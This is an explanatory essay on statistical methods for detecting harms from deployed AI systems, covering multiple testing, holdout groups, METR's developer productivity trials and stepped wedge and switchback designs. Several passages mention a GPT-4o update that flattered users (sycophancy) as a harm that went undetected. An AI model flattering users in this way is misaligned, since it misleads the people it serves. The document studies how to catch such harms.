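Suppose a study tests 20 independent outcomes at the two-sided 5% level, and the deployment affects none of them. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On average, half of false positives point towards benefit, so the chance of at least one false alarm about harm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Both chances are usually lower when the outcomes tend to move together.

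The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, a result must have a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real harms harder to detect. A study that had an 80% chance of detecting a certain harm at the 0.05 level has only a 41% chance at 0.0025.

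The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results, rather than the chance of having any. With 20 outcomes, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/20. The analyst then flags the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, along with all smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure flags four outcomes. Bonferroni would flag one, and uncorrected testing would flag five. Cheng and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg across the outcomes in each of their experiments, and the effects on judgment and willingness to make amends remained significant.

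### Is 0.005 too strict for harms?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the 0.005 significance threshold both to plan a study's size and to interpret novel claims. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold has about a 50% chance at 0.005, and needs roughly 70% more participants to restore the 80% chance.

The guidelines soften the strict threshold by treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and by allowing looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Many A/B tests of consumer products are that large, so the strict threshold matters most for small trials. Under the guidelines, researchers should also report all harms, whether or not they are statistically significant. But none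 of the 33 guidelines sets a different threshold for harms.

Their advice on the size of effect to plan for may be a bigger obstacle. Where a field has no benchmarks, they suggest planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the support centre, where the complaint rate was 3.5% without the assistant, 0.3 standard deviations is a rise of about 5.5 percentage points. A study designed to detect a rise that large would almost certainly miss the actual rise of 0.5 points.

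Whether the strict threshold suits a search for harm depends on how plausible the harms are and how serious each kind of mistake would be. The table below covers a hypothetical case in which researchers test 1,000 possible harms and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real one at the 0.05 level.

| Real harms among the 1,000 | Missed at 0.05 | Missed at 0.005 | False alarms at 0.05 | False alarms at 0.005 |
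|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 2 |

When one suspected harm in ten is real, the stricter threshold prevents about 20 false alarms but misses 30 more harms, so it is better only if a false alarm is at least one and a half times as bad as a missed harm. When one in a hundred is real, it prevents about 22 false alarms and misses only three more harms, so it is better unless a missed harm is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

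A looser threshold for flagging harm makes sense for harms that people already have reason to suspect, and a stricter one for a long list of speculative harms. Sycophancy in HH, an OpenAI model update, was a suspected harm because expert testers had noticed something wrong. A false alarm would have delayed the update while OpenAI ran more tests, whereas missing the problem exposed hundreds of millions of people to it.

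An organization can also reverse the burden of proof by registering the largest harm it will accept and keeping the system only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Suppose the support centre had set a limit of a 1 percentage point rise in complaints. Its study of 20,000 customers per group, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.87 points, would have passed. The study of 2,000 per group, with an interval of −0.7 to +1.7, would have failed, even though its estimate was the same and it found "no significant difference". Under this rule, a small study makes a system harder to approve, so an organization that wants approval has a reason to pay for a large one.

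## Running a holdout group and keeping it free of the AI

A company with millions of users can run a large study cheaply by launching the system to almost everyone and withholding it from a small holdout group. The statistics are the same as for the support centre. The difficulties are practical, and the hardest is that people now have many other ways to get AI.

### Setting up the group

The operator first chooses whether to randomize by person, device, or group. Operators usually randomize by person, because randomizing by device might give someone the assistant on their phone but not on their laptop. If people share an account or work closely together, it is better to randomize by household or team. Effects that spread through a whole market or through shared data need different designs.

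A person's assignment should never change during the study. Companies can ensure this with a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. The software combines each account number with a phrase unique to the study, hashes the result, and puts the person in the holdout group if the number ends in 00. This selects about 1% of accounts. The software assigns new customers the same way as soon as they sign up. Reusing the phrase in the next study would select the same people, so any lasting effects of the first study would distort the second.

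The operator must then withhold the assistant everywhere it appears, including in emails and on the phone line, and maintain the old service. If it stops updating its help pages after the launch, the study will compare the assistant with a neglected service, which will make the assistant look better than it is.

The software should also log exposure, the moment when a person reaches the screen where the assistant appears. In the holdout group, it should log the moment when the assistant would have appeared.

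Before looking at any outcomes, the analyst should check that the group sizes match the design. With 20 million users, a 1% holdout should contain 200,000 people, give or take about 450. If it contains only 198,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and some fault is probably removing people from the data. Even this 1% shortfall can bias the estimate. Suppose 2% of all users have a bad outcome, but 10% of the missing people had it. Losing them would lower the holdout group's measured rate from 2% to 1.92%, so an assistant with no effect would appear to raise the rate by 0.08 percentage points.

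The operator should decide in advance when the study will end. An analyst who tests the results after each of ten equal batches of data, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 19% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The operator still needs to be able to stop early if the system is hurting people, so the plan can allow a few interim checks with stricter thresholds.

### What the holdout group goes without

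Holdouts and A/B tests both compare random groups, but they can answer different questions.

| Design | Comparison group has | Everyone else has | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short A/B test of an update | The previous version, for two weeks | The new version | The update's effect in its first two weeks |
| Holdout from one feature | The current product without the assistant | The current product | The assistant's effect, given the rest of the product |
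| Holdout from all recent changes | The product as it was in January | The current product | The combined effect of every change since January |

A holdout group that receives none of the recent changes can reveal harms too small for any single test to detect. If each of ten updates adds 0.02 percentage points to the complaint rate, each A/B test may miss the increase, but together the updates add 0.2 points. The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Ten features that each raised time in the app by 1% may raise it by only 4% together, because they compete for the same attention.

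A company that keeps a holdout group on an old version of its product must maintain that version, including security fixes, and cannot tell which later change caused a harm. It also has to measure the right outcome. Comparing users with a group kept on a much older model might have revealed the sycophancy that OpenAI's March and April 2025 versions of GPT-4o shared, but not if OpenAI had recorded only users' approval.

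### How much a 1% holdout can detect

Suppose 2% of the 20 million users have some bad outcome during the study, such as losing money to a billing error, and the analyst counts each person once. The standard error of the difference between the 200,000 people in the holdout group and the other 19.8 million is

√[0.02 × 0.98/200,000 + 0.02 × 0.98/19,800,000] ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would have a stated chance of finding, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level, it is about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates fall beyond it. Here that is about 0.09 points. A rise of that size would mean more than 17,000 additional bad outcomes among the people with the system, and the study would still have a one-in-five chance of missing it.

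Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the holdout because it is the smaller group, so its size matters far more than the number of people with the system.

| Share held out | People held out | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 10,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

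Exposure logs can recover some precision. If only one user in ten ever reaches the assistant's screen, averaging over everyone shrinks the effect on those users to a tenth of its size. The 1% holdout could then detect an effect on them only of about 0.9 points or more. Comparing only the users who reached the screen with the holdout users who would have reached it lowers this threshold to about 0.28 points. The comparison is fair only if the assistant does not influence who reaches the screen.

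### Withholding a useful system, exposing people to an untested one

The usual justification for withholding a possibly helpful system from 200,000 people is what medical researchers call equipoise, which means that informed people are uncertain whether the system leaves users better or worse off. High benchmark scores don't remove that uncertainty. Withholding a helpful system from 1% of users also affects far fewer people than giving a harmful one to the rest. If the system prevents a bad outcome for one person in a thousand, about 200 people in the holdout miss that benefit. If it causes one at the same rate, launching it to the other 99% harms about 19,800 people, and without a comparison group the operator may never find out.

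The justification for withholding the AI from a holdout group weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates, and it is weakest for essential services. An office that already knows its assistant helps people get emergency payments should not withhold the assistant from some of them just to measure the benefit more precisely.

People who receive an untested system are also part of an experiment. If the company gave the system to 1% of users and withheld it from 99%, the standard error above would be about the same, so the company could measure common harms about as precisely while exposing far fewer people. This is the better way to start when serious harm is plausible.

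Whether the operator can undo the deployment matters too. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, proposes running randomized trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use at each release (METR, 2026). Some models would therefore be released before a trial covered them. METR considers this acceptable only where release decisions are reasonably reversible, for example where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards later, and where the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

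For a minor product feature, a general notice that the company runs experiments may be enough. For health advice or access to benefits, the case for individual consent and independent review is strong. But when people are asked for consent, some may refuse, and they may differ from those who agree.

### METR's first developer experiment

METR encountered this problem while measuring how AI affects software developers' speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of METR's two experiments, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

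Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to assign each task to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, but AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive. METR avoided this problem by settling the list of tasks before the toss and measuring the time each one took.

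When METR allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When METR disallowed AI, developers could still use search engines, some of which use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

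The 19% comes from a regression, a method for estimating an effect while adjusting for other factors:

log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable "AI allowed" is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%. Adjusting for forecast time made a large difference because, by chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

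Developers mostly followed their assignments. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings by hand and found AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where METR had disallowed it. Developers prompted no AI model in 16.4% of the 44 recordings where it was allowed. AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points, and dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.78 gives a slowdown of roughly 24% on tasks where permission led developers to prompt a model. This is rough because many developers also used AI autocomplete, which the 16.4% does not account for. Contamination usually biases an estimate towards zero, so these few violations are unlikely to explain the slowdown.

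The check on group sizes was less conclusive. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, a split of 55% to 45%, although the study was designed to split tasks evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time by chance. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and dropped another 24 for reasons they said had nothing to do with AI. Developers with no failed tasks had a similar slowdown, of 21%.

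These results come from experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues also found that autonomous agents could often write the core of a solution but omitted documentation or important tests. A benchmark that scored only the core would not have measured the remaining work.

Some developers were already avoiding doing tasks without AI. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes a developer who did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without it. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as neat tasks, even though AI might have helped more with them.

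If developers withhold a task before the coin toss, the comparison among the remaining tasks is still unbiased, but the experiment estimates AI's effect only on the work they were willing to risk doing without AI. Abandoning a task after the toss is worse, because the two groups of tasks may no longer be comparable.

### The second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when coding agents were becoming common. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. This time, METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

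| Experiment | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

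Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest of these tasks, work without AI would appear faster than it was, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took, and the quality of the finished work sometimes differed between tasks done with and without AI.

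METR thinks that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates are probably a lower bound. The argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, which is uncertain because participants in the first experiment were wrong about whether AI helped them at all.

An outside reanalysis offers some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The evidence is weak because TFD gave no uncertainty intervals for these figures and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast.

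TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed. But the 30% to 50% figure in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks that were missing. The table below shows how much the estimated saving depends on things the experiment could not observe. It assumes a 6% saving on submitted tasks and measures work by how long it would take without AI.

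| Share of work withheld | If it would save 12% | If it would save 50% | If it would save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% overall | 10% overall | 14% overall |
| 30% | 8% overall | 19% overall | 31% overall |

More participants would not narrow this range unless they also submitted the tasks that others withheld.

The same selection could hide harm, because the people least willing to give up an AI companion or tutor may be those who depend on it most. A trial that needs their consent could miss the users most likely to suffer from dependence.

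### People who get AI elsewhere

People who agree to go without AI may use it anyway. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted AI trials with drug trials, where the control group usually cannot obtain the drug. Someone with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. People can also pick up AI-based strategies from colleagues or classmates. Both problems grow as studies become longer and more realistic.

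Contamination makes harms harder to detect. Suppose an AI tool raises the rate of serious errors by 2 percentage points among people who use it or an equivalent tool. If 90% of the AI group and 40% of the control group use such a tool, the groups will differ by only 1 point (2 × 0.5), compared with 1.8 points if nobody in the control group used one. The contaminated study would need more than three times as many people to detect the same harm.

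Whether the holdout group's use of other AI tools is a problem depends on the effect being estimated. A city that wants to know what its benefits assistant changed should let the holdout group use free chatbots, but that use would bias an estimate of the effect of AI compared with no AI.

The available alternatives also change over time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Another warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the point of comparison hide a large total change. For example, five yearly studies could each find that a new system adds little to what people already use, even though the five systems together transform how people work.

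Updates to the AI during the study can also complicate the estimate. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the randomized comparison is still valid, but it estimates the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the update before others, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment. Developers can help by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version, or at least by labelling each version so that it can be recorded.

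To limit contamination, interviewees suggested blocking websites, supplying restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart and monitoring what people use. Researchers can also let participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they used AI. Paying for good results may encourage the control group to cheat by using AI. Most of this advice comes from studies with recruited participants, and companies have fewer ways to control what their customers do elsewhere. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

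Removing control participants who broke the rules, as some interviewees also suggested, can create a false effect. Suppose a tool has no effect on failure rates. In each group, a fifth of participants are struggling and fail 40% of their tasks, while the others fail 10%, so both groups average 16%. If the struggling people in the control group use the tool anyway and the researchers remove them, the control group's rate falls to 10% and the tool appears to cause six more failures per hundred tasks. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group, report the intention-to-treat effect, and use the recorded violations to estimate the effect on compliers.

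### Remedies when people refuse

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay should bring in some of the missing developers and tasks, but it may attract people who care more about money than the typical developer. A short study also has less time to detect harms that build up gradually.

Paying people to work without AI may be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and a language model estimated the salaries. It suggests that a future survey should remove some respondents' access for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without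 AI grows.

Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding the ones where AI helps most. METR describes an eight-week biology trial from 2025 in which the research group Active Site gave 153 novices the same tasks and randomly assigned them to work with AI or with only the internet. AI did not significantly raise the share who completed all three core laboratory tasks. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models appeared while it ran. Fixed tasks also provide less information about the work people would have chosen for themselves.

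Researchers could instead assign each person to use AI for all of their work or none of it. Participants could then no longer avoid the no-AI condition by choosing which tasks to submit, but they would be more tempted to refuse to join. The study would also lose precision, because one person's tasks resemble one another. With m tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The later METR study had about 14 tasks per developer. If ρ were 0.2, its 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

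In a randomized encouragement design, researchers offer a random half of participants something that makes them more likely to use AI, such as a free subscription. They then estimate the effect on compliers, the people who use AI only if encouraged. Nobody has to give up AI, which solves the ethical problem of withholding it, but the design works poorly once most people already use it. If encouragement raises use from 80% to 90%, the difference in outcomes between the two groups is only a tenth of the effect of use, so the study needs about 100 times as many participants as one with perfect compliance. The estimate also doesn't cover enthusiasts like those who refused to join METR's control condition, because they would use AI without encouragement.

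Comparing two versions of an AI system is usually easier because everyone gets AI. METR notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward after recruitment, since most of the costs are fixed. Version comparisons are a good way to find out whether an update made something worse but, as with the benefits assistant, they miss harms that both versions cause. In principle, analysts could add the results of successive version comparisons to the result of an older trial against no AI, but the errors would accumulate. Ten independent comparisons with a standard error of 0.03 points each would have a combined standard error of about 0.1 points, and the older trial might no longer apply to today's users.

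### Estimates without a control group

Some evaluators now ask people or models to estimate what would have happened without AI. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made them about three times as fast and raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, and many of them presumably knew how wrong the developers' estimates in its first experiment had been. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

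These methods are cheap, but neither involves observing anyone working without AI. They are particularly weak for measuring side effects, because people may not notice a harm or may blame it on something else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a broader mix of evidence to study a whole company: model performance, computing power, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated the effect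 of AI from other causes.

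## Randomizing the order of a rollout

A holdout group has to go without the AI system, and many developers refused to do that in METR's second experiment. People may be more willing to wait for it. Organizations often introduce a system in phases because they can't install it and train everyone at once. If the operator randomizes the order, it can compare people who have the system with people still waiting for it, even though everyone gets it eventually. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers phased rollouts an underused source of evidence, and a fairly cheap one because many companies already deploy this way.

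### Parallel groups with delayed access

The operator lists everyone who is due to get the system, splits the list at random, and makes half of them wait.

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | On | On |
| Group B | Off | On |

The difference between the groups in months 1–3 estimates the effect of access. From month 4 both groups have the system, so the difference estimates only the effect of three extra months of access. The design suits outcomes that respond within the waiting period, and systems that affect only the people who use them.

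The design also assumes that waiting for access doesn't affect outcomes. People who know that an AI tool will arrive in April may put off hard tasks until then, which would distort the comparison. One warning sign is a sudden change in group B's outcomes when the operator announces the schedule, before anyone in the group has access.

Small groups can differ by chance. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a parallel-group trial with 238 physicians of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. To reduce such differences, the researchers chose at random only from assignments that balanced the groups on burnout, time spent on notes and clinic days per week.

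### Assigning whole clinics or schools

An operator cannot always give a system to some individuals and not others. For example, an AI tool that reorders a hospital's waiting list affects every patient on it. In such cases, Wilder and Zhou advise randomizing whole hospitals, schools or service centres. The Kenyan trial of an AI tool assigned it by clinician, so each clinician's patients formed a group. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a Brazilian trial, uses cities as groups.

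| | Patients | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clinics drawn at random | 4,500 | On |
| The other 50 clinics | 4,500 | Off |

Patients at the same clinic share staff, equipment and a neighbourhood, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each extra patient adds less information. If a group has m members whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

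where σ² is the variance of one person's outcome. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It is the same factor that reduced METR's 800 tasks to the equivalent of about 220 independent ones.

With 90 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78. The 9,000 patients then give about as much information as 3,200 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of √2.78 ≈ 1.67. If 5% of patients have a given complication without the system, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if the patients were independent.

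Adding clinics helps more than adding patients. Doubling the number of patients at each clinic raises the effective sample from 3,200 to 3,900, while doubling the number of clinics raises it to 6,500. An analyst who ignores the grouping of patients by clinic will underestimate the standard error. In this example, a test at the usual 5% level would then find an effect about 24% of the time when the system had none.

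The comparison is biased if the assignment influences who joins each group, for instance if anxious patients avoid the clinics that use AI. A change in the number or mix of patients after the trial starts suggests this is happening. A trial with few groups can also end up with very different clinics on each side by chance. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, note that matching similar groups before randomization can make the two sides more comparable.

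### The stepped wedge

In a stepped wedge, every group starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time, with no switching back. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, illustrate the design with ten groups in five sequences. A smaller version has three clinics and four periods:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
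| Clinic A | Off | On | On | On |
| Clinic B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Clinic C | Off | Off | Off | On |

The design suits a system that an organization can't remove after installing it, or can't install everywhere at once. According to *The batched stepped wedge design*, the design may also need fewer groups than a standard group-randomized trial, because each group can be compared with its own past.

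Its weakness is that most "off" observations come early and most "on" observations come late, so any other change over time gets mixed up with the system's effect. Suppose better staffing alone would have cut the error rate at every clinic from 10% in period 1 to 9%, 8% and 7% in the next three, and the AI adds one percentage point wherever it is on. The average error rate is then 9.3% with the system off and 8.7% with it on, so the system appears to reduce errors even though it increases them.

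Analysts can avoid this by modelling calendar time:

error rate = clinic effect + period effect + θ × (system on) + random error

The period effect captures changes that all clinics share, and θ is the system's effect. In this example, the model correctly estimates θ as +1 point. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* calls modelling time crucial. But an abstract in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, held in 2016, cites a review in which 67% of published stepped wedge trials had not adjusted for time trends.

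The model also assumes that the effect starts immediately and stays constant, but some harms grow, for instance as staff get out of the habit of checking the AI's work. Suppose the system adds nothing to a clinic's error rate in the first period of use, one point in the second and two in the third, and nothing else changes. The model then estimates that the system reduces the error rate by half a point. This happens because clinic C's error rate stays level when it starts using the system in period 4, while the rates at A and B rise by a point. The model attributes part of that rise to a general trend, so C's level rate looks like a benefit of the system.

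*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) recommends letting the effect vary with the length of exposure unless there is compelling evidence that it is immediate. An effect can also change on a particular calendar date. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) says this problem has received less study. It is a realistic concern with AI because a vendor can update the system at every site on the same day.

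### A stepped wedge trial of an AI scribe

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, ran a stepped wedge trial of an AI scribe, randomizing when each clinician got access. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving everyone the scribe at once was impractical. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), the 66 clinicians got access in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial. Because everyone had the scribe from week 13, only the first 12 weeks allow a comparison with clinicians who were still waiting for it.

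With an ambient AI scribe, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, according to the summary in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the last group to get access happened to start with the worst burnout, 2.74 on average, versus 2.36 and 2.33 in the other two. Because this group spent the longest without the scribe, simply comparing burnout with and without it would have exaggerated the benefit. Their model included terms for each clinician and each period, which should remove most of this bias.

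The result for work outside working hours was less robust. The researchers initially estimated that the scribe cut this work by about 30 minutes, but data processing had created some extreme values. When they excluded the top 3% of observations, the estimate shrank to about 11 minutes, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

### The switchback

A taxi company that operates in only one city has no other city to compare it with, but it can turn an AI system on and off for the whole city, choosing at random which periods have the system on.

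| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | On | Off | Off | On | Off | On |

Everyone in the city has the same system at any given time, so a switchback can estimate the global effect, including effects from drivers competing for passengers. It suits systems that are easy to turn off and outcomes that respond quickly.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes what was in effect a switchback at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI flagged suspicious chest X-rays for immediate reporting. Staff could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of prioritizing the X-rays.

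Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritization cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without. If the trial had measured only reporting time, prioritization would have looked like a success. The confidence interval for its effect on time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly a week either way, so Woznitza and colleagues go too far in saying the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritization had no impact.

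X-rays often waited more than a day for a report, so those taken on "off" days may have queued behind prioritized ones from the day before. If so, the trial overestimated the improvement in reporting time because of carry-over, in which the system's effects persist after a switch.

Carry-over can also hide a difference between two policies. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, compare a dispatch rule that always sends the nearest driver with a better one that keeps drivers available where demand will be high. Just after a switch to the nearest-driver rule, drivers are still well placed, so that rule performs unusually well. Just after a switch back, drivers are still badly placed, so the better rule performs unusually badly.

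The estimate of a harm can shrink in the same way. Suppose permanent use of an AI dispatcher would raise the average wait from 8 minutes to 10, but waits stay at their old level for an hour after each switch. If the company alternates four-hour blocks with the dispatcher on and off, the average wait is (8 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 9.5 minutes in the "on" blocks and (10 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 8.5 minutes in the "off" blocks. The estimated harm is then one minute instead of two.

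Discarding the first hour of every block as a burn-in period gives the correct answer in this example. In practice, carry-over usually fades gradually, so a burn-in leaves some bias. Hu and Wager show that it still helps considerably when the effects of past assignments fade exponentially. Making a standard switchback 64 times longer cuts its error only to about a quarter, but to nearly an eighth with suitable burn-in periods.

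Analysts can check for carry-over by plotting the outcome against the time since the last switch. If the outcome is still moving towards a new level when a block ends, the blocks are too short. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchback experiments to find out how long carry-over lasts.

Longer blocks reduce carry-over but leave fewer random assignments. A company that records a million rides in four weeks but randomizes once a day has only 28 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is a poor guide to what such a study can detect. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution where carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly.

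Switchbacks are a poor way to look for harms that build up over months. If drivers gradually forget how to find their way without the AI, turning it off for a day will not restore the skill, so the loss will affect both "on" and "off" days. Hu and Wager's method assumes that no such lasting effects exist.

### Staged releases that support inference

Releasing a system to 1% of users first limits the damage from a fault, however those users are selected. The remaining users are a valid comparison group only if the company picks the 1% at random. If it starts with volunteers or the easiest sites, the comparison is likely to be confounded.

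Early evaluations of AI scribes had this problem. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, the US health system Sutter Health specifically selected 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders or champions of medical technology. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* has no control group and acknowledges that early adopters may have answered favorably to please their organization's leaders. Wilder and Zhou recommend that pilots like these limit their main claims to whether a system is feasible to deploy and what problems came up.

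An organization that wants to start with volunteers can recruit twice as many as it needs and give the system to a random half. The result applies only to people who would volunteer, but the comparison is valid. The same approach works for an organization that wants to start with sites where the system is easy to deploy. If an organization is unwilling to randomize the order at all, as happened with the hospital wards in a trial that Hargreaves and colleagues discuss, analysts need methods that rely on stronger assumptions.

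When a randomized release grows from 1% to 10% and then 50%, analysts should compare people with and without the system within each stage, then combine the results. Pooling everyone would mix the system's effect with changes over time, as can happen in a stepped wedge trial, because most of the observations with the system come from later stages.

### Stopping early when harm appears

The operator should check for harm before each expansion. This is especially important in a stepped wedge, because no comparison group remains after the last group switches.

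As in a holdout study, testing at the 5% level at every check raises the chance of a false positive, here to about 14% with five equal batches of data. Two standard rules bring it back to 5% by requiring smaller p-values:

| Share of data collected | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
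| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early but keeps the final threshold close to 0.05. The Pocock rule is better at catching large harms quickly. Suppose the support centre planned to study 20,000 customers per group, and the assistant raised complaints from 3.5% to 5%. At the first check, with 4,000 customers per group, the Pocock rule would have an 82% chance of stopping the rollout, compared with 11% for O'Brien–Fleming. If the assistant raised complaints only to 4%, even the Pocock rule would have only an 11% chance of stopping it then, so passing an early check is weak evidence of safety.

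An operator can use the Pocock rule for harm and the O'Brien–Fleming rule for benefit. This makes sense if a false alarm only delays the rollout, while a premature claim of success exposes everyone to a system that may not work.

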